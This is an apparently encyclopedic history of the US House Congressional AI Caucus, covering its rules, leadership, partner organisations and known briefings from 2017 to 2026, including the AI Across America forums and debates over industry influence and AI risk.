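# Briefings and educational events of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, 2017 to 2026

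## What the caucus is and how its briefings work

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) is a bipartisan group of members of the US House of Representatives that exists to teach Congress about artificial intelligence. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched it in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. Caucuses of this kind are voluntary groups of members who share an interest, and they cannot pass or amend bills. The AI Caucus mainly holds briefings, which are informal sessions where people from companies, universities and civil society groups talk to members and their staff. The main audience is usually staff, who draft bills and advise members on votes. The Senate has a separate AI caucus, and the House has a newer group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is concerned with the security and safety risks of advanced AI.

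### What the rules allow and forbid

Caucuses are easy to start, and Congress has many of them. There were 820 member groups across both chambers in 2021–2022, up from 124 thirty years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023). Of these, 408 were Congressional Member Organizations, a formal status that a caucus gets by registering with the Committee on House Administration, which manages the House's internal business. The AI Caucus has this status. To register, a group submits a letter with its name, purpose, officers and a staff contact, and it must register again in every two-year Congress.

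The benefits of registration are small. A registered caucus may ask to use the House's internal mail and intranet. Its members may assign their own office aides to caucus business and write about the caucus in official communications and on their official websites.

According to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations’ Handbook* (2023), a caucus has "no separate corporate or legal identity", cannot employ anyone and receives no funds. The Congressional Research Service explains that it also gets no office space, separate website, free official postage or official money for stationery. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept funds, goods or services from private individuals or organisations to support it, though members may spend their own money. In 1995, the House abolished an older type of member group that had more access to official resources.

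The one exception, since 2015, is that a very large caucus can become an "eligible" organisation and pool money from members' office allowances to pay its own staff. To qualify, it needs at least three House employees working for it, and at least 30 members must have shared the cost of such staff in the previous Congress. Eleven caucuses had this status in 2021–2022. Even eligible caucuses may not accept in-kind help of any monetary value from a private source for an official activity.

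The AI Caucus works on a much smaller scale. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), a register dated February 2026, lists four chairs for it, each with one aide. The aide in Jay Obernolte's office was also the contact for a caucus on advanced air mobility. Each caucus keeps its own membership list, so the register covers only officers and doesn't give the AI Caucus's total membership.

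The caucus can invite speakers but cannot commission research or employ anyone to plan a programme, so the expertise has to come from outside, and often the organising does too. IBM hosted the first briefing that the caucus announced, in June 2017, and the caucus later planned a series of forums, AI Across America, with the nonprofit SeedAI. Inviting outsiders is common among caucuses, but an organisation that supplies the staff, topic and panel probably has some influence over what Congress hears. It is not clear how this help fits with the ban on private goods and services, and the public descriptions of these events do not show who paid for what.

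### Mission, motto and leaders

The mission of the Congressional AI Caucus is to inform policymakers about the "technological, economic, and social impacts" of progress in AI, and to ensure that Americans benefit as much as possible from rapid innovation in the field. It promises to bring in experts from academia, government and the private sector. Apart from its commas, the wording is the same as on the caucus page archived in 2018, eight years earlier. Neither version contains the word "risk" or "safety". "Impacts" could cover both, but a reader who knew only the mission statement would think the group was mainly interested in spreading the benefits of a new technology.

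Its motto is "Educate then Legislate". Olson used it in the Congressional AI Caucus' *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, a press release from the end of their two years together, and said the two of them had improved Congress's knowledge of AI by bringing together experts, lawmakers and stakeholders. The two halves of the motto overlapped in practice. The caucus' *Our Mission*, a release on its archived site, records that Delaney and Olson joined three senators in introducing the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017, seven months after the launch. They did so as individual members, since a caucus cannot introduce bills. The bill was largely a plan for more education, as it would have created a federal advisory committee to study AI's economic opportunities and effects.

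Leadership has passed through five line-ups:

| Congress | Chairs | Vice chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | John Delaney (D, Maryland), Pete Olson (R, Texas) | |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Jerry McNerney (D, California), Pete Olson | |
| 117th (2021–2022) | Jerry McNerney, Anthony Gonzalez (R, Ohio) | Anna Eshoo (D, California), Michael McCaul (R, Texas) |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul | Don Beyer (D, Virginia), Jay Obernolte (R, California) |
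| 119th (2025–2026) | Don Beyer, Michael McCaul, Jay Obernolte, Doris Matsui (D, California) | |

The two parties have always had equal numbers of leaders in the caucus. The last row lists the four chairs named on the caucus's website in July 2026. Since 2021, the vice chairs have gone on to become chairs, which gives the group more continuity than its changing line-ups suggest.

### Inside a briefing

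The AI Caucus organized a virtual briefing on AI for congressional staff, probably in 2020 or later, judging by the format. Jo Ann Barefoot of the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, a nonprofit that works on technology and financial regulation, moderated one of the sessions. The fullest public account found is Regulation Innovation's *Congressional AI Caucus Briefing*, a three-sentence notice on the Alliance's website that gives no date or programme and names no speaker other than Barefoot.

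The caucus convened the briefing for staff, and the mention of "a session" suggests that there were several. The aim was to explain what was happening in the marketplace and what Congress could do to promote the development of safe AI, so safety was part of the stated purpose of at least one caucus briefing. It is unclear what "safe" meant here. It could have referred to reliable lending software or to keeping advanced systems under human control.

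A better documented briefing took place on 12 March 2021. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) held it with the House and Senate AI caucuses to mark the new edition of the institute's AI Index, an annual report that measures progress in the field. Stanford HAI's invitation, *AI in 2020*, lists the topics as what had happened in AI in 2020, the effect of COVID-19 on the industry and where the United States stood in a global race for leadership. Only congressional staff could attend, and they had to register with a congressional email address. As the outside partner, HAI supplied the report, the speakers and the invitation. Four people connected with the Index (Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli, Terah Lyons and Michael Sellitto) were to present its findings and take questions and feedback within an hour.

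Members of Congress attend some events alongside staff. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, an undated article from about 2019, McNerney said that most caucus meetings draw few people. The AI Caucus, he said, averaged around 15 members of Congress, in a room often "packed shoulder to shoulder" with staffers, even on days when members normally fly home. This is a co-chair's estimate of his own group's turnout, and there are no public attendance lists to check it against.

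### Hearings, and briefings that leave a record

Clark and Lyons had spoken to Congress three years before the Stanford briefing, under very different conditions. On 18 April 2018 they testified at a hearing, a formal session of a congressional committee. The transcript, *Game Changers* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2018), first lists the time (2:02 p.m.), the room and the six members present. Clark was then at OpenAI and Lyons at the Partnership on AI. The other witnesses were Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard. Will Hurd, who chaired the Subcommittee on Information Technology, swore in all four. Each had five minutes, timed by a clock with warning lights, and their full written statements went into the record.

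Because of that procedure, anyone can check who argued for what. Shapiro asked for "light touch regulation" and flexible policy. Clark told the members that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient" because the technology was moving too fast, and proposed shared norms for the field, including norms on safety research. Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, read out a warning from a report OpenAI had co-written that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and harder to attribute. For March 2021, Stanford's page gives a subject and a list of names, but not what Clark and Lyons told the staff or what the staff asked them.

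Informal briefings have some advantages. An aide who does not know what a neural network is can ask without a stenographer recording the question, and a speaker can admit to doubts that a sworn witness with a written statement might not mention. If McNerney's figure of 15 members is right, it is also more than twice the attendance at Hurd's hearing. The disadvantage is that people outside the room cannot tell whether the staff heard a balanced account or a sales pitch.

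But an informal briefing can still leave a record. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, a private body that runs educational events alongside a different House and Senate caucus, does this often enough to show that it is practical. On Friday 12 June 2026 it held an hour-long lunchtime session for congressional staff on AI and cybersecurity. The event page, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, lists the four panellists (from Google, Comcast, the law firm Venable and New America's Open Technology Institute) and the moderator from the American Enterprise Institute, and links to a video, a transcript and photographs. Nobody took an oath, and the panel leaned towards companies and their advisers, but readers can see that lean and check the transcript to judge whether it mattered.

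House rules may explain part of the difference. They bar a caucus from hiring staff or running a separate website, whereas an independent organisation can do both and can maintain an archive as members change. No comparable organisation has built an archive for the AI Caucus.

### Sorting the events

Since so much depends on who ran an event, each one in the following sections carries one of three labels.

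"Held by the caucus" means that the AI Caucus convened the event and no co-organiser is on record. One example is the panel on real-world applications of AI on 21 September 2023. Its only known speaker was Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, who called for "straightforward legislation" to ensure safe AI. The evidence is a short entry in the law firm Akin Gump's AI policy log, *Congressional AI Caucus Convenes Panel on Advancing AI* (2023). The label is provisional because such a short entry may have left out a partner.

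"Held with a partner" describes events that the caucus as a body held jointly with an outside organisation, whichever of them did the organising. The Stanford briefing is the clearest example.

"Attended by its members" means that somebody else ran the event and caucus members attended or spoke, even if the publicity featured their titles. In June 2023 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and caucus member, opened a staff briefing on AI in financial services organised by BSA, a software industry group. Dozens of staff attended, according to Rep. Bill Foster's *BSA Experts Discuss AI Financial Services Congressional Hill Briefing* (2023). The moderator was Austin Carson, president of SeedAI, the caucus's partner on AI Across America, so the same people can appear under more than one label. Six months later Obernolte and Beyer, then vice chairs, spoke at a summit held by the news outlet The Messenger,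 according to Akin Gump's *House and Senate AI Caucus Members Participate in AI Summit* (2023).

The Congressional Staff Association on Artificial Intelligence has a similar name but is separate from the caucus. Its events, such as a briefing on AI benchmarks co-hosted with the ARC Prize Foundation, do not count as caucus events.

### What the websites leave out

The caucus's website does not list its briefings. As of July 2026, the home page had the mission statement and the names of the four chairs, and the "About" page repeated the mission statement.

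Older versions of the caucus's website also contain little about its briefings. The site from Delaney's time, preserved in a government web archive, has three press releases from between May 2017 and April 2018, and the only event they mention is the IBM briefing. In the launch release, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, the caucus said it had "already begun meeting with experts" but didn't name any. Under Olson, the site had a media page with press releases, news articles and a video of Delaney talking about his bill, but no recording of a briefing. In November 2020, the latest news on the home page was still Olson's farewell to Delaney, who had left Congress almost two years earlier.

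For the next Congress, the Congressional & Federal Government Web Harvests' *U.S. House of Representatives Offices and Organizations* gives the archive's list of House sites from 2022. It includes caucuses on blockchain, cybersecurity, wine and motorcycles, but none on AI. The archivists may have missed a site, but the evidence for those years still has to come from elsewhere, mainly partners' pages and copies of press releases.

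A briefing is most likely to have left a record if someone outside the caucus wanted credit for it or was tracking AI policy for clients. Companies, trade groups and research institutes with a communications office are therefore probably over-represented, while a lone academic's talk to twenty aides may have left no record. For the same reason, if the surviving notices don't mention a subject such as catastrophic risk, that is only weak evidence that nobody brought it up.

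## 2017 to 2022: jobs, reassurance and AI outside the technology centres

### The first briefing

The AI Caucus held its first briefing on 28 June 2017 with IBM as host, so it falls under "held with a partner". Reporters covered it, so more of a record survives than for most later events. John Delaney appeared with David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson line of AI products, and Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple. The press reports mainly give what the three told reporters, which may differ from what members and staff heard at the briefing.

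They talked mostly about jobs. In The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*, all three played down the prospect of mass unemployment. Delaney said the idea that AI would leave people without work was "not well founded", and Kenny expected "a lot more good than disruption". The article also cited two business leaders who were more worried. Elon Musk of Tesla saw a "good chance" that automation would lead to a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce had warned of "digital refugees", meaning workers displaced by AI.

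Delaney sounds less cheerful in Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*. He compared AI to globalisation, which he thought had done good overall but not for everyone, and he called the neglect of the people it hurt a "failure of public policy". He said AI too would "be negative for a bunch of people" unless government acted. The two reports are compatible, since total employment can stay steady while some workers are badly hurt.

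He and his host disagreed about what to do for those workers. Delaney thought it was too early for specific solutions, but he didn't reject a robot tax, which would make it more expensive for companies to replace people with machines. He pointed out that anyone who wanted government to manage a lot of disruption would have to find the revenue somewhere. He thought wage support for jobs that society needs but the market pays poorly was more realistic in the short term.

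Kenny had rejected both the tax and a basic income in an open letter to Congress dated the day before the briefing. He called them "short term cop-outs" that ignored a shortage of workers with the skills to work alongside AI, and he wanted schools and colleges to emphasise skills over degrees. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*, the letter also dismissed predictions of mass job loss and of an AI "overlord" as "fear-mongering". Kenny argued that going without the technology would do more harm, for instance by leaving a patient's illness undiagnosed. His case for retraining works only if there are enough new jobs and the people who lose the old ones can learn to do them. IBM also had a commercial interest in opposing a tax on automation, which would have fallen on its customers.

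Kenny and Delaney were closer on explaining algorithmic decisions. Kenny told reporters that people had "a right to know how that decision was made" and that AI "cannot be a blackbox". He said IBM had built Watson so that it could always show how it reached a conclusion, and a person could then check it for bias. Delaney was willing to consider legislation if the industry did too little about transparency. Kenny was describing his company's product, though, and the large neural networks that later came to dominate the field have no such built-in way to explain their reasoning.

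### Balance and money

Delaney told Nextgov that he wanted to give lawmakers a "balanced perspective", so that policy would start from facts rather than fears of widespread unemployment. This wording is slightly slanted, because it treats one side of an open economic question as fear. The known speakers leaned the same way. In its launch release, the Congressional AI Caucus had promised to hear from "experts who are modelling the changes to come", but the press accounts of the first briefing mention no economist, trade unionist or critic of the industry. Garfield offered his association's help with educating Congress in future.

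Cheryl Chumley, an opinion columnist, went after the caucus from another direction in The Washington Times (2018). On 8 March she argued that its members were well placed to push policies "that fills their own pockets", and cited donations listed by OpenSecrets, a website that tracks campaign money:

| Caucus member | Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Polis (D, Colorado) | Foundry Group, a venture capital firm | $73,250 | 2007–2018 |
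| Jared Polis | Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit on space policy | $5,400 | 2017–2018 |
| Jared Polis | Alphabet, Google's parent company | $2,700 | 2017–2018 |
| John Delaney | JPMorgan Chase | $70,600 | 2011–2018 |
| Derek Kilmer (D, Washington) | Microsoft | $19,200 | 2017–2018 |
| Derek Kilmer | Boeing | $10,500 | 2017–2018 |
| Debbie Dingell (D, Michigan) | Boeing | $15,200 | 2017–2018 |

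She also asked whether the FUTURE of AI Act, with its 19-member advisory committee, would put a fox in charge of the henhouse.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. US companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so totals like these combine gifts from employees and political action committees. Boeing and JPMorgan used AI but had many other reasons to care who sat in Congress, and Microsoft and Boeing are big employers in Kilmer's home state. Foundry comes closest to being an AI donor, since it had invested in a travel app and a music-writing startup that used the technology. Chumley connected none of the donations to a briefing, a speaker or a vote, and she listed none from IBM and none to Pete Olson, the Republican co-chair. The choice of speakers is a better reason for worry, because it shaped what Congress heard.

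### How the founders talked about risk

At the first briefing, Delaney complained that lawmakers who hear about AI think of the *Terminator* films and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. He said there would really be "millions of steps" along the way, and that industry and government would have to deal with unemployment and the ethics of algorithmic decisions as they went.

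That July, Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". When NPR (2017) interviewed the two founders in October, Olson said that Musk was playing on people's fear of change and that AI taking over the world "won't happen". He explained that these machines learned over time from what they had done, and that this was their great value. This is a weak argument, because people who worry about losing control of AI usually count learning among their reasons, since the makers of a system that learns do not write out its behaviour in advance.

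Delaney gave a better answer. He didn't rule the danger out. He imagined AI-controlled drones that could "kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds", but said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before anything like that happened, through programming, transparency and rules that government and companies would make together. This depends on the dangerous steps being visible and slow enough for someone to act on them, and on officials understanding what they see. To help officials understand, he wanted federal departments to report regularly on how AI would affect their fields over the next five, ten and 25 years: the Treasury on financial markets, Defense on weapons, and Labor on employment.

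Olson was still giving his answer in 2019, by which time Jerry McNerney was co-chair. He told a forum run by GovCIO Media & Research that smart people bring up AI and "they say Armageddon", but "these machines will never become humans" and "we control what they'll do". A machine can do harm without becoming human, and whether people will stay in control is disputed. But Olson immediately added that people have natural biases and must keep them out of the programs.

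The founders dismissed the idea of machines beyond human control or put it off to a distant future, but they readily accepted that AI could be biased or opaque and that it would cost some people their jobs. Delaney spoke repeatedly about those people. At a media event in December 2018, which both founders attended but the caucus did not hold, he said that in a country that has not prepared, change acts as a "great sorting machine of winners and people who get left behind". Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* also reports the reply of Steve LeVine, an Axios editor, who said people had been hearing for a year that everyone would keep their jobs or get better ones, "and that's not true". He expected "a tornado" to go through the workplace within a decade.

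GovCIO Media & Research attributed the packed caucus meetings that McNerney described in 2019 partly to the same worry, that AI would eliminate a large share of American jobs. Olson reassured the forum's audience by pointing to computer hardware companies that had moved into software and services. But a company can make that move without keeping the same employees. McNerney was more careful, saying that AI would replace some parts of jobs, but that the remaining parts would still matter and could lead to new opportunities.

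No dated caucus briefing from 2019 or 2020 has come to light, so there is no telling what those full rooms heard.

### Human values, cars and the missing subjects

A few weeks after the NPR interview, Olson sounded much less relaxed. He had just attended a congressional briefing called "Machines that Learn: Can They Also Be Taught Human Values?", and he told a reporter that "we've got to get control of it because it's pretty scary". PJ Media's *Congressman* (2017) does not name the organiser, so the event counts only as one that a caucus member attended. Its title is close to the question researchers now call alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Of the known events in these years that a caucus leader attended, this one came closest to the subject of losing control of AI.

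The surviving parts of the discussion are about data and cars. Olson's pickup truck sent his dealer an alert when a tire was low, which he described as the car "narcing on me". He reasoned that if information could get out of a vehicle, an attacker could get in and perhaps take over the steering. He wanted continual testing for weak points. He also wanted Congress not to interfere in the market as long as companies protected safety, privacy and individual rights.

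The panellist David Danks, who headed the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical of how the country was handling these issues. He said Uber was ahead in self-driving software because it had more data. He also said that companies were making the important decisions about personal data themselves, while regulators and judges went by what seemed right to them and the public had no open debate. In his view, the United States had "sort of abdicated", whereas the European Union had taken a hard line with its data protection law.

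Self-driving cars came up constantly in the founders' interviews. Olson told NPR that they would greatly reduce fatal accidents and restore mobility to elderly and disabled people, and that lawsuits would settle who pays for mistakes. There is no record of an AI Caucus briefing on them, but the Congressional Robotics Caucus held one on 24 October 2017 that is easy to mistake for an AI Caucus event. The engineering society ASME reported that it was co-hosted by IEEE-USA and Carnegie Mellon, which both sit with ASME on the Robotics Caucus's advisory committee. Finch Fulton, a deputy assistant secretary, spoke about the federal role and the Department of Transportation's new guidelines. The AI Caucus may have seen no need to hold its own briefing.

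No caucus event before 2023 on facial recognition or deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) has turned up either. National security is harder to rule out as a topic. The Stanford briefing of March 2021 covered America's place in a global race for AI leadership, and an archived copy of the caucus's Twitter feed from 2018 includes a reposted remark that the US private sector was ahead of China's. The remark may come from an event, but the surviving text gives neither a speaker nor an occasion.

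The same feed briefly mentions a panel on AI in health care hosted by ACT, a trade group for app developers. Olson gave the opening remarks, so a member attended this event too. The Congressional AI Caucus called the panel "interesting" but did not record what the panelists argued. Caucus staff sometimes spoke at events themselves. At *Assessing the AI Agenda*, an event held by the Wilson Center, a think tank, about the Congress that began in January 2021, staff from the House and Senate AI caucuses discussed current proposals and what oversight to expect.

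### AI Across America

By 2022 the caucus was asking who would get the new jobs created by AI, and where, more than whether AI would take people's jobs. When McNerney and his co-chair Anthony Gonzalez named Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul vice chairs, they also announced AI Across America, a series of forums on bringing AI education, training and research to communities around the country. The vice chairs presented this partly as a matter of safety. The caucus quoted them calling investment in research and education "a key way to ensure" that AI develops safely and ethically. The chairs promised to announce "lines of effort and potential outputs" after an exploratory period, but no such announcement has surfaced.

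SeedAI, the caucus's partner, was about a year old. Its founder, Austin Carson, had worked for McCaul in Congress and then spent three and a half years at Nvidia, where he helped set up the government affairs department. Most of the world's AI training runs on Nvidia's chips.

The series opened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 June 2022, with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as a third host. The advance notice, in TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics*, listed Eshoo and people from 16 organisations. Fourteen were companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI. The other two were Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, and the California College of the Arts. Participants then split into five off-the-record discussions on equity, startups, what communities need to build AI, the people and tools for testing it, and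 its use in the public sector.

Chicago came next, on 4 August, at a cultural centre on the city's South Side. TheBridge was a co-organiser this time, and its notice has a rather different list of speakers:

- Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of Congress from Illinois
- Erwin Gianchandani, who led the National Science Foundation's new technology directorate
- Tyrance Billingsley II, founder of Black Tech Street
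- Will Hurd, who had chaired the 2018 hearing, had since left Congress and now sat on OpenAI's board

The discussions were meant to cover how AI could avoid the "historic pitfalls of tech adoption", who faced barriers to taking part, and how people who did not know where to start could enter the field. Carson meant the two places to contrast. He later said that Stanford was a place to ask what the technology industry had got wrong and what it had tried to do about it, while Chicago was a place to ask what people had experienced and what those who wanted to help had wrongly assumed.

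The third forum was in Houston, near McCaul's district, in the second half of 2022. McCaul and Carson argued for it in an InnovationMap guest column, *Now is the time to plan for the future*. They said that China had a far larger population and could spend faster, so America could not spare the talent it would lose by letting the cost of entering AI keep rising. They added that technology built from the viewpoint of a small group brings "disproportionate harm and unknown risks". The CHIPS and Science Act, a new law that funded semiconductors and research, let communities apply for money. A fourth forum followed in Washington, D.C. No speaker list has been found for the third or fourth forum. All four count as held with a partner.

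In a talk to public affairs professionals, published as Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022), Carson advised them to put effort into bodies such as the AI Caucus and to "add value in a way that does also address your concerns". Anyone who did the groundwork early could "get ahead of lobbying", he said, because the process would then mostly run by itself. He also told them not to capture the groups that do the educating. He said staff needed the help and were often embarrassed by how little they knew, as he had been when he was the AI specialist in his own office. Even so, his advice describes how an organisation can influence policy through a briefing programme without appearing to lobby.

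In the same talk, in October 2022, Carson raised a problem that had hardly come up at the caucus's known events. He described a panel on testing AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. One person there would never agree to validate a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following month. Another thought that any validation would be out of date before it was finished. Carson said "we are before the crazy part still," and was alarmed that the panel had then moved on, although companies were already selling the technology.

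His answer was the test bed, a shared site with computers, data and staff where companies, officials and safety researchers could study such models in realistic settings. Local colleges and businesses would use the same equipment for their own projects. Test beds in many states could then connect to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal pool of computing power and data. The plan was also politically shrewd because it gave members of Congress something to offer their constituents.

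The results so far are more modest. In written comments for a *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* in 2023, Carson traced a follow-up programme called Hack the Future to the forums. Denzel Wilson, who managed SeedAI's grassroots work, gave a Senate subcommittee later figures in *Testimony of Denzel Wilson* (2024). By September 2024, nine Hack the Future events had reached more than 250 students, and SeedAI had given nine institutions over $90,000 in small grants, or about $10,000 each. These figures come from SeedAI and don't show how many students went on to work in AI. A pilot of the research resource had started that January, but Congress had not funded the full version, for which a federal task force wanted $2.6 billion over six years. SeedAI's role in a consortium of community colleges is less clear, because Carson wrote that SeedAI was creating it, while Wilson credited Miami Dade College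 with the launch and described SeedAI as a partner.

The partnership's largest project was a public red-teaming event, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. SeedAI, the AI Caucus, the White House science office and several other groups began planning it early in 2023. After trial runs with students in Texas and at Howard University, 2,244 people tested models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention. SeedAI and its community partners brought 220 students and entrepreneurs, some from Tulsa, where Billingsley's group is based. Wilson told the senators that ordinary people were good at finding harms related to demographics and personal experience, but that companies would still have to do thorough testing of their own.

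## 2023 to 2026: generative AI and the growing demand for safety briefings

### The caucus after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised even the AI Caucus. Don Beyer, who had gone back to school for a master's degree in machine learning, said he was probably better informed than the average member and was still "stunned". In February 2023, Goba (2023) reported in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the caucus had 32 members. The caucus wanted to recruit more members, get aides who understood AI into congressional offices, and run education programmes so that the rest of Congress would know enough to regulate the technology.

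Some members thought ignorance was the main reason Congress had done so little. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, blamed much of the delay on "technological illiteracy". Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, was working on a bill for a bipartisan commission that would recommend how to regulate AI. He said Congress would take that step "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about". The caucus's motto, "Educate then Legislate", expresses the same idea, but AI may change faster than Congress can learn about it. Goba doubted that Congress would catch up, because it still had not regulated social media almost 20 years after Facebook's launch.

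Jobs had been the main subject in the founders' years, but members who spoke to Semafor mentioned them less. They worried about data privacy and about students using ChatGPT to do their homework. Beyer asked how children would get an education if they could "just cheat the whole way through". Michael McCaul, by then co-chair, planned to work with the Commerce Department to end all exports of American AI technology to China. Members also hoped, for example, that AI would take over medical paperwork and suggest better treatments.

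Jay Obernolte said people would be surprised how much time he spent teaching colleagues that the biggest risks were not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". The caucus's founders had made much the same point about *The Terminator*. Neither remark is a good answer to researchers who worry about losing control of AI, since they mostly have software in mind rather than robots. But Obernolte was ranking the risks, so he may have taken loss of control seriously and still put it below privacy or China.

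### Two events in 2023

In the last week of March 2023 the caucus held an AI primer with IBM and Austin Carson, the president of SeedAI. According to Axios, the invitation said Congress had "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is", how widely people were using it, how it affected everyday life, and what it could and couldn't do. The organisers aimed "to remedy that in Congress". No account of what IBM and Carson told the audience has surfaced.

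IBM's message in Washington at the time is better documented. Christopher Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, feared a "techlash" and stressed that consumer products such as ChatGPT carried fundamentally different risks from IBM's own work. He wanted rules that depended on how AI was used, so that a chatbot's medical advice would get more scrutiny than its choice of a Greek restaurant. There is a good case for that approach, but IBM had a commercial interest in persuading Congress that the dangerous AI came from other companies, and it was now helping to explain to Congress what AI could do. It had also hosted the caucus's first briefing in 2017.

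A week before the primer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had published a petition for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The petition warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and soon had more than 1,600 signatures. Somebody at the primer may well have asked about it, which makes the missing account more regrettable.

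Large companies had many other ways to reach members that month. Representatives of IBM, the software company SAP, two trade groups and the nonprofit EqualAI sat on a panel at a retreat for centrist House Democrats. Beyer spoke periodically with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but also consulted think tank researchers and the chair of a federal advisory committee on AI. A veteran lobbyist told Axios that smaller companies found it harder to be heard than Google, IBM and Microsoft, which already had relationships in Washington. The caucus, which had no staff of its own, could have made up for this by inviting people whom members would not otherwise meet, but most of its known speakers in 2023 came from companies or already had good connections.

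On 21 September, at the caucus's panel "Advancing AI: Real-World Applications", Tom Siebel of C3 AI spoke about how the government could handle AI's risks. Akin Gump's short notice doesn't specify which risks he meant or what his "straightforward legislation" would require. The phrase could describe either a rule against biased hiring software or a licence for training the most powerful models. Any other panellists remain unidentified.

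Caucus members attended The Messenger's summit on 5 December but did not host it. According to Akin Gump, Obernolte spoke about the "AI Learning Curve" and Beyer about the next steps towards legislation. The other speakers included the heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Three years without a dated event

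No known AI Caucus event is dated between January 2024 and early December 2026. The caucus doesn't list its briefings, so it may have held several in this period, possibly including the undated virtual session that Jo Ann Barefoot moderated. Even so, a nearly three-year gap in the record is surprising for a group that mainly holds briefings, especially when Congress was hearing about AI so often.

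This may be partly because the House set up an official body to do similar work. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson chose Obernolte to lead a task force on AI, with Lieu as co-chair and 12 members from each party. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* reported 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months, with speakers from industry, civil society and government. Obernolte dropped the usual practice of running meetings by seniority and party, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the task force, praised the "pretty collaborative environment" that resulted. Obernolte was also a vice chair of the AI Caucus during this period, and he can't have had much time left to organise a second series of talks on the same subject.

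Caucus leaders still appeared at events held by other groups. In May 2024 Beyer joined Lieu and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, on a panel at a Capitol Hill forum held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. Brad Carson, the group's president, moderated. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum* (Gastfriend 2024) also lists two Republican senators, Todd Young and Joni Ernst, as participants. The forum counts only as an event that caucus members attended.

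Beyer also used his caucus title to argue about policy. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. In a press release, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025), Rep. Don Beyer called the order "an attempt to kill responsible safety reforms passed by states" and said the states were wise to take the lead in the absence of a strong federal response. He was speaking for himself, and the caucus as a body took no known position.

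### Who else was teaching Congress

Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker in early 2023, planned to bring in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to give members a crash course in new technology, and Stanford HAI ran boot camps on AI for congressional staff. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted members and staff to learn specifically about catastrophic risks from AI and how quickly they might arrive.

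Most of its briefings approached that goal indirectly. The Center for AI Policy's *Events* lists sessions in 2024 and early 2025 on elections and deepfakes, privacy, education, the future of music, and cybersecurity. At the privacy session, a Federal Trade Commission technology adviser, a law firm partner, an academic and an analyst from the R Street Institute think tank discussed a proposed federal privacy act, according to the center's *June 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Privacy* (2024). The center argued that such subjects "shed light on how and why to manage AI's risks". That is plausible for cybersecurity, but a session on music could easily have passed without any mention of catastrophic risks.

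The center's Advanced AI Demo Day was much more direct. Student safety teams from 14 universities showed members and staff how AI could design bioweapons, take over armed drones and control humanoid robots. Such demonstrations can convince people that a danger is technically possible, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The center also kept good records. The Center for AI Policy's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024), a page on the first House briefing of that year, has photographs, the panellists' names and a full transcript.

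By April 2026 members were raising the subject themselves. At a roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee on 16 April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Other members asked about fake pornography, energy use and how to attract AI companies to their districts. Dave Min, a California Democrat, said he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. This account comes from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news article that Min reposted.

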